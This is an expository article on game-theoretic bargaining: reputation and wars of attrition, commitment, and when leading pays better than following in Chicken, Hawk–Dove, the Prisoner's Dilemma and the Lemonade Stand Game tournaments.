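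A flexible player does best to imitate an obstinate one. If it makes a softer offer, it reveals that it is flexible while its opponent may still be obstinate. The opponent then has good reason to wait, and the flexible player gains nothing by delaying its concession. When offers are frequent, revealing flexibility therefore amounts to conceding, so flexible players hold to the full demand until they concede completely.

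Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives the rate of conceding much as in Chicken. If player $i$ concedes, it gets what $j$'s demand leaves, $1-\alpha_j$. Waiting costs $i$ interest on that amount, at its discount rate $r_i$. If $j$ concedes first, $i$ gets $\alpha_i$ instead, which is better by $\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1$. Player $i$ is indifferent if $j$ concedes at the rate $\lambda_j$ for which

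$$r_i(1-\alpha_j) = \lambda_j(\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1).$$

Chicken fits this formula. When one player yields, the two together get 3 more points a round than when both insist, and the player who insists gets 2.5 of those points. Each player therefore demands five sixths of this gain, which gives $\lambda = 0.25r$ as before.

The contest now has a deadline. Only flexible players concede, so the longer an opponent holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If player $i$ doesn't concede at the start, every flexible player in its position would have conceded by time $T_i = -\ln z_i/\lambda_i$. With 1 percent of players obstinate and a discount rate of 1 percent, that takes about 1,840 rounds in Chicken. After that, the only pairs still holding out are the one in 10,000 in which both players are obstinate, and they never agree.

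Both players must run out of flexible types at the same moment. Suppose player 1 ran out first. A flexible player 2 would then know that waiting was hopeless and concede at once. But a flexible player 1 would foresee this and hold out a little longer to benefit from the concession. To make the two times coincide, the player with the longer $T_i$, whom Abreu and Gul call the weaker one, must concede at the very start with probability $1 - z_i z_j^{-\lambda_i/\lambda_j}$. The table applies this formula to pairs that are alike except in one respect. Each player has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate unless the row lists a different value.

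| How the players differ | Weaker player | Chance that it concedes at once |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Neither | 0% |
| Discount rates of 1% and 2% | The one at 2% | 90% |
| Obstinate with probability 1% and 5% | The one at 1% | 80% |
| Demands of 60% and 80% of the surplus | The one demanding 80% | 90% |

The second row reverses the odd result for unequal patience, since a small chance of obstinacy is enough to make the impatient player the likely loser, as in Wunder and colleagues' account. The third row shows how much a reputation for stubbornness adds to a player's payoff. In Chicken, the player with a 5 percent chance of being obstinate averages 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 a round, and the other averages 1.5. The last row shows that greedy demands can backfire, because a larger demand leaves the opponent with less to lose by waiting.

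Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as obstinate players become very rare, and that if many different demands are possible, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A player with half the other's discount rate gets two thirds. But in the symmetric Chicken match, neither player is weaker and concedes at the start, so the clash between flexible players still lasts about 200 rounds on average, however rare the obstinate ones are.

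In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) extended this reasoning to repeated games. Their obstinate type is a Stackelberg leader, which in Chicken is Bully. They show that when rounds follow each other quickly, every equilibrium comes close to the same war of attrition, in which each player yields at the rate $r\,l/\bar g$. The term $l$ is the other player's loss per round in the clash, and $\bar g$ is that player's gain per round from winning, both measured against yielding. In Chicken these are 0.5 and 2, which again gives $0.25r$. A few genuine Bullies in a population can therefore make flexible players act like Bullies for hundreds of rounds.

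The proof requires the two players to be equally patient and each to be either flexible or a Stackelberg leader. If they choose at the same time, the follower must also get only its security level when the leader gets its best outcome. Chicken meets this condition because the follower gets 1.5, which is its security level. Battle of the Sexes doesn't, because the follower gets 1 and its security level is only 0.75. Atakan and Ekmekci do include a version of Battle of the Sexes in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice.

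Atakan and Ekmekci (2013), in *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players*, treat games of common interest, in which both players want the same outcome, separately. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, describes a theorem by Cripps and Thomas about one such game, in which both players get 1 if they both choose B and nothing otherwise. Even if each player may be committed to B, there are equilibria in which patient players earn almost nothing. A player can show that it has always played B, but not that it will keep playing B once the other joins in. Wolitzky calls games with two long-lived reputation builders "subtle and not well-understood".

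### Committing before the bargaining starts

In a war of attrition, a flexible player can stop at any time. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargainers often try to give up that freedom so that the other side has to concede. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives the example of a union leader who keeps announcing that they will resign unless wages rise by 50 percent, which makes it very hard for them to accept much less. If both sides do this, they can reach an impasse that neither can end.

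Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) showed that rational players with full information may do exactly that. Suppose two players share a surplus of 1. Each can stay uncommitted or pay a small cost $c$ to bind itself irrevocably to a demand, and neither sees the other's choice first. If neither commits, they split the surplus equally. If one commits, the other takes what is left. Incompatible commitments leave both with nothing. Pei restates the proof, which rules out choices in two steps:

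1. Committing to half or less is always worse than staying uncommitted, because the player pays $c$ and never gets a larger share for it.
2. Any commitment that remains is for more than half, so two commitments always conflict. A demand $\beta$ below 1 then succeeds only against an uncommitted player. The player would do better to demand everything with probability $\beta$ and stay uncommitted otherwise. This gives it at least as large a share on average, and it pays the cost less often.

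Each player is left with two choices, committing to demand everything or staying uncommitted. In two of the three equilibria, one player takes the whole surplus. In the third, both randomise. If the other player commits with probability $p$ and commitment costs $c$, demanding everything earns $(1-p)-c$ and staying uncommitted earns $(1-p)/2$. These are equal when $p = 1-2c$, so a lower cost makes a clash more likely. When $c = 0.01$, each player commits 98 percent of the time, they clash in 96 percent of cases, and each earns 0.01 on average.

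The two peaceful equilibria disappear when commitments can fail and attempting one costs little enough. Suppose each attempt holds with a fixed probability $q$ below 1, and the other player is trying to take everything. A player who stays uncommitted gets half the surplus if the other's attempt fails and nothing if it holds. Making the same attempt lets the player take everything when its own attempt holds and the other's fails, which raises its expected share by $q(1-q)/2$. If an attempt costs less than that, both players try, and they reach an impasse with probability $q^2$, which is 81 percent at $q = 0.9$.

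In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982), each player makes a demand without knowing how costly retreat will be. If the demands conflict, each privately learns its own cost and chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a simple version in which retreat is either free or, with probability $q$, costs more than the whole surplus. Some equilibrium always carries a risk of impasse, and if $q$ is below one half, every equilibrium does. Moderate demands don't last when $q$ is small, because a player who asks for more than a compatible share will probably face someone who can retreat freely, and the risk that both are stuck is only $q^2$.

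Dutta then lets the cost of retreat take any value in a range, and lets both players learn both costs almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. Dutta's example is the dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill, in which the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands. Huge rallies showed everyone how much Hazare would lose by retreating, and the government backed down. In this setting, unlike in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a greedier demand has a drawback because it leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding, which makes that side more likely to hold out. If both players face the same cost, no equilibrium ends in an impasse. The same is true if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

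Pei shows that repetition can also moderate demands. In Pei's model the players bargain in every period, and if neither commits, they repeat their last successful division, so a concession today sets a precedent. When players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Players are still tempted to demand everything, since winning the whole surplus once would set a very favourable precedent. But each player is likely enough to be committed to half that such a demand would usually end in conflict. Pei proves that these equilibria exist, but not that players would find them. If the fallback division doesn't depend on past agreements, repetition has no effect, and players only ever commit to demanding everything.

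Laboratory subjects have been more moderate than most of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs play an ultimatum game over 12 euros, with a new partner each round. If they disagreed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first commit to a minimum share without seeing the other's choice. Both tended to commit to about half, and in the late rounds disagreement cost them almost nothing. Without commitments, responders kept rejecting low offers, and the losses continued.

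This is only indirect evidence against the models of impasse, because commitments in the experiment were free and never failed. Ellingsen and Miettinen's first step depends on commitments having a cost, and Crawford's model depends on uncertainty about whether they will hold. In the experiment, any two commitments that added up to exactly 12 euros and left the proposer at least 2 were an equilibrium, including an equal split, which was easy for both players to find.

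## Which mix of opponents makes leading pay better than following?

Whether leading earns a higher payoff than following depends on how many of the opponents also lead. Four payoffs are enough to calculate the number of leaders above which following does better.

### The break-even share

Let $LF$ be the average payoff of a leader against a follower. Define $LL$, $FL$ and $FF$ in the same way, with the player's own type first. If a share $x$ of the opponents are leaders and the rest are followers, a leader can expect $x\,LL + (1-x)\,LF$ and a follower $x\,FL + (1-x)\,FF$. The leader's advantage is the difference:

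$$(1-x)(LF-FF) \;-\; x\,(FL-LL).$$

The first bracket is the gain from leading a follower instead of following one. The second is the loss from clashing with a leader instead of giving way to it. If both brackets are positive, leading pays as long as

$$x \;<\; \frac{LF-FF}{(LF-FF)+(FL-LL)}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even share.

In Chicken, Bully scores 3.5 a round against a follower, while two followers without memory average about 2.5 each. Against a Bully, a follower scores 1.5 and a second Bully scores 1. Leading therefore gains about 1 point a round against each follower and loses 0.5 against each Bully, so it does better than following as long as Bullies make up less than about 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the opponents.

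The table repeats the calculation with the scores Littman and Stone measured for their two Q-learners. They didn't publish the learners' scores against Bully, but a learner that insists by accident in one round out of twenty averages 1.475. The last row uses the two firms' profits from the Stackelberg example.

| Game and followers | LF | FF | FL | LL | Leading pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
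| Chicken, idealised followers | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Chicken, learners without memory (Q0) | 3.375 | 2.452 | 1.475 | 1 | 66% |
| Chicken, learners with memory (Q1) | 3.374 | 2.868 | 1.475 | 1 | 52% |
| Duopoly | 1,800 | 1,600 | 900 | 0 | 18% |

Bully earns the same from both kinds of learner. The break-even share drops from two thirds to about one half only because the learners with memory do better with each other, which makes following more attractive. In the duopoly, leading pays over an even smaller range of shares. A firm that leads a follower earns only 200 more than each of two followers would, and a firm that meets a leader earns 900 less by leading than by following. If two followers could collude by producing 30 units each, they would each earn 1,800, as much as a leader earns against a follower, so leading would have no advantage at any share.

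The break-even share also depends on how quickly followers adapt. If a follower in Chicken insists for a fraction $t$ of the match before giving way to Bully, Bully averages $3.5 - 2.5t$ against it. When $t$ is above 0.4, Bully earns less than the 2.5 that followers earn with each other, and it does worse than a follower against every type of opponent. Littman and Stone's scores leave out the time followers take to adapt, so their break-even shares apply only to very long matches.

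### When one of the conditions fails

If $LF$ is no higher than $FF$, an algorithm gains nothing by leading followers, and following is at least as good whatever the mix of opponents. This is true of Bully in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the followers have learned to cooperate with each other. They earn 3 each when they meet, while a Bully that always defects soon earns only 1 against them.

If $FL$ is no higher than $LL$, leading does at least as well as following against another leader, so it is at least as good whatever the mix. This is harmless in Assurance, where two Bullies both cooperate and get 3 each. The condition also holds in Chicken if the leaders can give up, since two identical leaders in a war of attrition average 1.5, as much as a follower gets from a leader. Leading still gains 1 point over following against followers, but if everyone leads, everyone averages only 1.5.

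If both conditions are reversed, the formula still gives the break-even share, but leading does better than following above that share instead of below it. The same calculation can compare any two types, such as Bully and Godfather in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Against Godfather, Bully gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 1.4, while Godfather averages 0.9. Two Godfathers get 3 each per round, and two Bullies get 1 each. Bully is the better choice only if more than 1.6/1.7, or 94 percent, of the opponents are Bullies.

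### Adding Godfather to the mix

Followers and Bullies may also meet leaders with more moderate demands. Let $b$, $g$ and $f$ be the shares of Bullies, Godfathers and followers without memory among the opponents in Chicken. Godfather gets about 3 from a follower, slightly more than the 2.85 that Littman and Stone measured. The expected payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bully:}\quad & b + g + 3.5f\\
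\text{Godfather:}\quad & b + 3g + 3f\\
\text{Follower:}\quad & 1.5b + 3g + 2.5f.
\end{aligned}$$

If $g$, $f$ and $b$ are the shares of Godfathers, followers and Bullies among opponents, Godfather averages $2g - 0.5f$ more points than Bully. It scores 2 points more than Bully against a Godfather and half a point less against a follower, so it does better when there are more than a quarter as many Godfathers as followers. Godfather's advantage over a follower is $0.5f - 0.5b$, which is positive when followers outnumber Bullies. When 20 percent of opponents are Bullies, 20 percent are Godfathers and 60 percent are followers, Godfather averages 2.6 points, Bully 2.5 and a follower 2.4.

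Godfather has a smaller advantage over followers that cooperate well with each other. In Littman and Stone's experiment, it scored 2.948 against a learner with memory, only 0.08 more than such a learner scored against another of its kind. Against a Bully, it still scores about half a point less than a follower does. In a field with few other Godfathers, it therefore outscores these learners only if they outnumber the Bullies by about six to one.

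### One entrant and a whole population

These formulas help someone choosing one program to enter against a fixed field. In a small tournament, the answer changes slightly if each program also plays a copy of itself. With nine other entries in Chicken, Bully and a follower without memory earn the same if six of the nine are Bullies. With the extra match, they earn the same if five are Bullies. Bully's total is then 5 × 1 + 4 × 3.5 + 1 = 20, and the follower's is 5 × 1.5 + 4 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 20.

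In an evolving population, by contrast, the mix of opponents changes as players copy whatever is doing well or as successful types leave more offspring. If leaders do better than followers, they become more common and meet each other more often, until leading no longer has an advantage.

Biologists know this result from the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes two animals competing for a resource worth $V$. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and a Dove retreats as soon as it meets a Hawk. Two Doves share the resource and get $V/2$ each. Two Hawks fight, and the one that is injured loses $C$, which is more than the resource is worth, so each expects $(V-C)/2$. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets $V$ and the Dove gets nothing. With Hawks as leaders,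 the break-even share is

$$\frac{V/2}{V/2 + (C-V)/2} = \frac{V}{C}.$$

Worse injuries therefore mean fewer Hawks. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation and natural selection, a type's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Hawks earn more than Doves when their share is below $V/C$ and less when it is above, so their share moves to $V/C$ from any starting mix that contains both types.

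In Chicken with followers that earn 2.5 together, the same process leads to a population of two thirds Bullies and one third followers, in which both types average 1.83. Before any Bullies arrived, the followers averaged 2.5. The average payoff at any share $x$ of Bullies is

$$x^2 \times 1 + 2x(1-x) \times 2.5 + (1-x)^2 \times 2.5 = 2.5 - 1.5x^2.$$

A Bully and a follower earn 5 between them, as much as two followers do, so a match between them only moves points from one to the other. The whole loss comes from matches between two Bullies, which make up a fraction $x^2$ of all matches and lower each player's payoff by 1.5 a round. The first few Bullies hardly reduce the average because they rarely meet each other. Players keep switching to Bully long after the losses have become large, because each considers only its own payoff. With followers that earn 2.87 each when they meet, Bullies stop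 spreading sooner, and the average falls only to about 2.15.

When Godfathers are also present, Chicken has two stable outcomes, and the starting mix determines which one the population reaches. One is a population of Godfathers, which earn 3 a round. A rare Bully earns only 1 there, and a rare follower earns 3 but does worse than a Godfather whenever it meets another follower. The other is a population of two thirds Bullies and one third followers. A rare Godfather there clashes with the Bullies and rarely meets another Godfather, so it averages ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 1.67, while the others average 1.83.

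### Fair leaders can drift away

Bargaining models show how a population can lose its protection against greedy leaders. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) let obstinate players compete with "sophisticated" players, who recognise the opponent's strategy and adapt to it. When the amount to be divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. When the amount is uncertain enough, sophisticated players survive too. Their "flexibility attracts greediness", as Ellingsen wrote in an earlier working paper, and some negotiations fail.

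Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, found that the equal split can collapse even when the amount is certain. If the population contains only players who insist on half and players who adapt, both types get half of the surplus, so their shares of the population can drift. A player who demands everything gets the whole surplus from an adaptive opponent and nothing from one who insists on half. Demanding everything therefore earns more than half of the surplus on average once more than half of the population is adaptive.

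Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 players over 50,000 periods, with occasional random changes of strategy. Without adaptive players, the equal split appeared quickly and lasted. In a typical run with adaptive players, it held until about halfway through. A few players who demanded everything then spread and eliminated the adaptive players whose concessions they had profited from. With nobody left to give way, almost every negotiation failed and payoffs fell close to zero. The equal split returned after nearly 10,000 periods.

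The length of these breakdowns depended on how players learned from each other. In one set of runs, all players updated together every 50 periods. The average payoff was 0.30 when each player copied the best performer in a random group of five and 0.46 when all copied the best performer in the whole population, compared with 0.5 when every negotiation succeeds. Stronger imitation led to more breakdowns, but each one was much shorter.

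The same drift could occur in Chicken if followers earned 3 with each other. Without Bullies, Godfathers would then have no advantage over followers and might slowly disappear. Once followers made up more than four fifths of the population, Bullies could invade.

### Extortioners in evolving populations

Extortioners in the Prisoner's Dilemma face a similar limit. The example strategy with a factor of 3 averages 3.73 against an unconditional cooperator, who gets 1.91. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two extortioners get 1 each. In a mix of these two types, extorting pays better than cooperating only when extortioners make up less than 0.73/(0.73 + 0.91), or 44 percent, of opponents.

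Hilbe and colleagues studied such mixtures in the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. Extortioners with factor $\chi$ and unconditional cooperators can coexist there in the ratio

$$c(\chi - 1) : (b + c),$$

which the break-even formula reproduces. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\chi = 3$, one third of the players are extortioners. Greedier extortioners make up a larger share, because they leave a cooperator with little more than another extortioner would get.

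This balance breaks down when other strategies are available. With the same numbers, a player who always defects gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator, while an extortioner gets only 2.4. Both get nothing from extortioners, so defectors can invade. Tit for Tat can also invade, as can win-stay, lose-shift.

When Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations with all five of these strategies, extortioners were never the most common type, but they could help cooperation to start. Win-stay, lose-shift does badly among defectors because it keeps returning to cooperation and gets nothing in return. An extortioner among defectors earns the same as they do, so extortioners can become common by chance. If the population is large enough, win-stay, lose-shift can take over once defectors are rare.

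Extortion does better in very small populations, where earning more than the others matters more than earning a lot. In a population of two, an extortioner never earns less than its only opponent. In direct competition, win-stay, lose-shift earns more than extortioners only if the population has more than $1+\chi$ members, or at least five when the extortion factor $\chi$ is 3.

Extortion can also last if extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated host animals playing the donation game against microbes that live inside them, with each species evolving separately. When both evolved at a similar speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average. Evolving slowly kept the hosts from giving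 in and, once the microbes had learned to cooperate, from switching to plain defection. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect.

How players revise their strategies also matters. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on a network where they met only their neighbours. When players imitated successful neighbours, extortion died out whatever the payoffs. When each player instead chose the strategy with the highest payoff against its current neighbours, extortioners could coexist with the four other strategies if the temptation to defect was large enough. A likely reason is that imitation turns an extortioner's neighbours into extortioners, while the best response to an extortioner is to cooperate.

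People give in less readily than the followers in these models. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous players earned with theirs. Participants refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though refusing cost them money, and their refusal cost the extortioner more. The result may not hold in every setting, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the opposite conclusion.

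Such refusals can be a good strategy against an extortioner that adapts. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner maximises its payoff by offering a fair split.

In a population of learners, slow adaptation can help everyone, not only the slow learners. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 players of the donation game who repeatedly adjusted their strategies in the direction that raised their own payoff fastest. Each strategy had two probabilities of cooperating: $p$ after the other player cooperated, and $q$ after it defected. Cooperating more often raises a player's payoff if the opponent's $p - q$, the amount by which the player's cooperation increases the opponent's chance of cooperating, is greater than $c/b$, the ratio of the cost of cooperating to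 the benefit it gives the other player. This ratio was one half in the main simulations.

The players started with random strategies, and at first they all became less forgiving, until $q$ was close to zero. When all players learned at the same rate, too few still had a high $p$ by then, so the population ended in constant defection. When learning rates varied, the slow learners still had a high $p$, so cooperating raised the others' payoffs. The population then moved to Tit for Tat and on to a more forgiving version of it, with payoffs close to those of full cooperation. The slow learners had the same effect as Godfathers, although they followed the same selfish rule as everyone else.

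## What did the Lemonade Stand tournaments show about staying put and following?

The calculations so far cover players who meet in pairs. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three players meet at once, and any two of them can gain at the expense of the third if one leads and the other follows. Starting in December 2009, research groups entered programs in a series of tournaments of this game without knowing what the other teams would enter.

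### Three sellers on a circle

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes an island with twelve places for a lemonade stand around its beach, arranged like the hours on a clock. Every day three sellers choose their places at the same time, without communicating, and each customer goes to the nearest stand. Moving costs nothing, and a match lasts 100 days.

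A seller's payoff for the day is the number of places to the next stand clockwise plus the number to the next stand anticlockwise. Sellers at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock get 8, 7 and 9. If two sellers choose the same place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three do, each gets 8. The payoffs always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8.

Now suppose two sellers stand opposite each other, at 12 and 6 o'clock. Wherever the third seller stands, it gets 6, because the stands on either side of it are six places apart. The opposite pair earns the other 18, an average of 9 each. Each of them gets 6 from the empty half of the island, and they split the remaining 6 according to where the third seller is. If the third seller is at 2 o'clock, the seller at 12 gets 8 and the seller at 6 gets 10.

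The third seller's 6 is also the security level, because a seller that picks a place at random every day averages at least 6 whatever the others do.

Two sellers can form such a pair on purpose only if one stays put while the other moves opposite it. If both move on the same day, they will probably miss each other. There are three possible pairs and twelve ways for each to stand, so the sellers have to work out who will pair up and where just by watching each other move.

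A player that never changes its action usually does badly in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Someone who always plays rock in Rock Paper Scissors will soon lose every round. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, point out that staying put is strong in the Lemonade Stand Game because the other players' best replies help the player that stays. In a trial before the first tournament, a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones. Zinkevich, who ran the competition, told the entrants about this result.

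### When staying put beats following

In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues compare three simple types of seller. Stick chooses a place and never leaves it. Follow moves opposite where one of its opponents stood the day before, and prefers a Stick opponent if there is one. Random chooses a new place at random every day. The table gives the average payoff of each type against each pair of opponents.

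| Opponents | Stick | Follow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sticks | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Stick and Follow | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Two Follows | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Stick and Random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Follow and Random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Randoms | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When two Follows meet a Stick, both move to the place opposite the Stick and collide, so they get 6 each and the Stick gets 12. When two Sticks meet a Follow, the Follow goes opposite one of them. That Stick averages 9 and the other gets 6, so a Stick's expected score is 7.5.

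Suppose that a share $s$ of the opponents are Sticks and the rest are Follows. A seller meets two Sticks with probability $s^2$, one of each with probability $2s(1-s)$, and two Follows with probability $(1-s)^2$. In these three cases Stick earns 1 less than Follow, 1.5 more and 4 more. Its average advantage is therefore

$$-s^2 + 1.5 \times 2s(1-s) + 4(1-s)^2 = 4 - 5s.$$

Staying put scores higher than following as long as fewer than 80 percent of the opponents also stay put. For Bully in Chicken, with followers that have no memory, the break-even share was about two thirds.

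The share is higher here because followers compete for the same place. A seller that meets one leader and one follower gets 7.5 by leading and only 6 by following, because the other follower is already moving to the place it wants. Following is worthwhile only when the other two sellers leave that place free.

Random opponents reduce the advantage of staying put, since they don't compete for the place opposite a Stick. If one opponent is Random, Stick earns 1 more than Follow when the other is a Follow, and 1 less when the other is a Stick. With a share $r$ of Random players among all opponents, the break-even share of Sticks among the rest is

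$$\frac{4-2r}{5-r}.$$

The figure is 80 percent when no opponents are Random, 67 percent when half are, and close to 50 percent when nearly all are.

### The first tournament

Nine teams entered, and Sykulski and colleagues' own program, EA2, won. The scores below are average payoffs per round, with standard errors all close to 0.01.

| Entry | How it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EA2 | Judged its opponents, then stayed put or followed | 8.62 |
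| Pujara | Stayed put unless its payoff fell too low | 8.52 |
| RL3 | Stayed put or followed, with some extra tactics | 8.51 |
| Waugh | Mostly followed | 8.20 |
| ACT-R | Alternated between staying put and following | 8.15 |
| Schapire | Mostly followed | 7.75 |
| Brown | Used Bayesian and regret-based methods | 7.67 |
| FrozenPontiac | Mostly followed | 7.58 |
| Kuhlmann | Played at random | 6.99 |

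The three follower-like entries used versions of fictitious play, which assumes opponents will keep choosing each action as often as they have in the past and plays the best response. The near-constant Pujara beat all three, as the formula predicts for a field with few Sticks. But the best and worst followers were 0.62 apart, about twice the gap between Pujara and the best follower, so how well a team carried out its strategy also mattered a good deal.

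EA2 measures how closely each opponent resembles a perfect Stick or a perfect Follow. Its stick index for opponent $i$ is

$$s_i = -\sum_k w_k \sqrt{d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of places the opponent moved between day $k-1$ and day $k$. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and each day counts for three quarters as much as the day after it. A perfect Stick scores 0. The follow index works in the same way, but $d_k$ is then the distance between the opponent's place and the place opposite where another seller stood the day before.

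The index reacts quickly because, well into a match, the latest day carries a quarter of the weight. If an opponent has stood still for a long time and then jumps four places, its index drops by a quarter of the square root of 4, from 0 to −0.5. After one more day in place, the index rises to −0.375. Because of the square root, a large jump doesn't count much more than a small one.

EA2 stays put for the first five days and then picks the type that does best in the table. If one opponent looks like a Stick and the other like neither type, it moves opposite the first. If an opponent is following, it stays where it is. When the other two are already opposite each other, EA2 tries to separate them. It first stands on the same place as the one more inclined to follow, so that it and that opponent score only 6 each. Then it moves to one side, so that this opponent can do better by leaving its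 partner and pairing with EA2.

*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes a program called TeamUP, which draws on Littman and Stone's work and calls the two roles "lead" and "follow". EA2 chooses the partnership that currently looks most likely to succeed, while TeamUP learns how its opponents react when it leads or follows, and plans ahead. In a re-run of the first tournament without Brown's entry, TeamUP averaged 8.58 to EA2's 8.46. Part of its advantage came from getting the larger share of the 18 points it split with its partner, because the excluded seller tended to stand closer to the partner.

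### Who gains from a clash

Sykulski and colleagues also tested EA2 against every pair drawn from five of the other entries. It averaged between 8.64 and 8.93 against nine of the ten pairs, but only 6.84 against Pujara and RL3. RL3 was quicker to move opposite Pujara, and EA2 then spent much of the match trying unsuccessfully to get RL3 to partner with it instead. Sykulski and colleagues attribute the low score to EA2's opening moves, since its five days of staying put probably gave RL3 time to move opposite Pujara.

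RL3 kept its partner but averaged only 7.91, slightly less than an equal share, while Pujara averaged 9.23. Pujara gained from the conflict between RL3 and EA2. Whenever EA2 stood in RL3's spot, those two got 6 each and Pujara got 12.

When two sellers collide in the Lemonade Stand Game, the points they lose go to the third seller, whereas in two-player Chicken nobody gains the points lost when both players insist. Each colliding seller gets 2 points less than an equal share, and the third gets 4 more. The third seller therefore benefits while the dispute continues, just as the manufacturer in Wako and Ohta's model gained when both of its retailers tried to lead.

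For the same reason, the spread of leaders can't lower the average payoff in the Lemonade Stand Game. The average stays at 8 whatever the mix, including at the break-even share of 80 percent, where Sticks and Follows both earn 8. In Chicken, by contrast, the spread of Bullies lowered the average payoff from 2.5 to 1.83.

This depends on the constant sum, not just on having three players. *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (2021) describes a variant, the social distancing game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of its distances from the other two. If two players choose the same place and the third is three places away, they get 3 each and the third gets 6. The total is 12, half of what the players get when evenly spread, and the third player also gets less than it would if they were evenly spread.

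### Quick followers and patient leaders

By the second tournament, in November 2010, two of the three sellers quickly ended up opposite each other in nearly every match. If all three chose at random, this would happen in 22.9 percent of rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues found such a pair in 67.6 percent of rounds in the first tournament, leaving out Brown's very slow program, and in 96.7 percent in the second.

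Two sellers can also cooperate more harshly by standing on either side of the third, but this almost disappeared. If one seller stays at 2 o'clock, the others can stand at 1 and 3, which gives them 11 each and leaves it with 2. Rounds in which someone got less than 6 fell from 14.8 percent to 1.6 percent, compared with 41.7 percent under random play. The arrangement doesn't last because the seller in the middle has good reason to move. A seller facing an opposite pair gets 6 wherever it goes, so it gains nothing by moving. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that the short-term gain from trapping a seller may not have been worth missing the chance to build a partnership.

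Because pairs formed so reliably, the difficulty was getting into one. Wunder and colleagues re-ran both tournaments with two extra programs. One quickly moved opposite the steadier of its opponents. The other tended to stay put even when it was badly placed, with only a 2.5 percent chance of moving each round, so it waited 40 rounds on average before giving up.

| Added program | 2009 field | 2010 field |
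|---|---|---|
| Quick follower | 8.72, first | 7.80, tenth |
| Patient leader | 8.10, fifth | 8.30, first |

The same two programs swapped places in the rankings because their opponents had changed. Wunder and colleagues compared each entry's scores with those of idealised strategies. In 2009, five of the eight original entries in the re-run most resembled players that repeat their last action with a fixed probability and otherwise move at random. Such players seldom compete for the place opposite a steady seller, so a quick follower usually finds it free. In 2010, all nine original entries resembled players that wait for a partner and, if they don't get one, move opposite the steadier opponent. Against them, moving early probably made a seller less attractive as a partner.

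These results support the general idea behind the 80 percent figure, but they can't test the figure because real entries mix staying put with following, and researchers disagree about which they mainly do. Sykulski and colleagues describe Waugh's 2009 program as a follower, while Wunder and colleagues found that it scored most like a player that stays put 96 percent of the time and otherwise moves at random.

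People had more trouble finding a partner than the programs did. In *Coordination in Multi-Player Human-Computer Groups*, Mazliah and Gal had pairs of students play 30 rounds with EA2 as the third seller. Students who had practised only with other people stayed put much less often than EA2 did. Practice with two programs made students steadier, but they averaged 7.9 a round, compared with 7.8 for students with no practice, and the difference was not statistically significant. The three sellers' payoffs add up to a fixed total, which helps to explain this result. When one student got better at pairing with EA2, the other was more often left out. Among the students who had practised with two programs, the higher scorer in each game stood opposite another seller in about 25 rounds and the lower scorer in about 15, and the higher scorers did better mainly because they paired with EA2.

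### When some places are better than others

In the first two tournaments a seller could lead equally well from any place. For the 2011 tournament the organisers made some places more valuable. According to the tournament's website, *The Lemonade Stand Game*, a random draw gave each place 6, 12 or 18 customers for the whole match, and each customer was worth one point. The three sellers therefore shared 144 points a round on average, or 48 each.

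The Rutgers University program by Wunder and colleagues won with a score of 50.40, ahead of Harvard's with 49.00. Pujara, whose earlier programs had almost always stayed put, finished fifth of eight with 47.88, just under an equal share.

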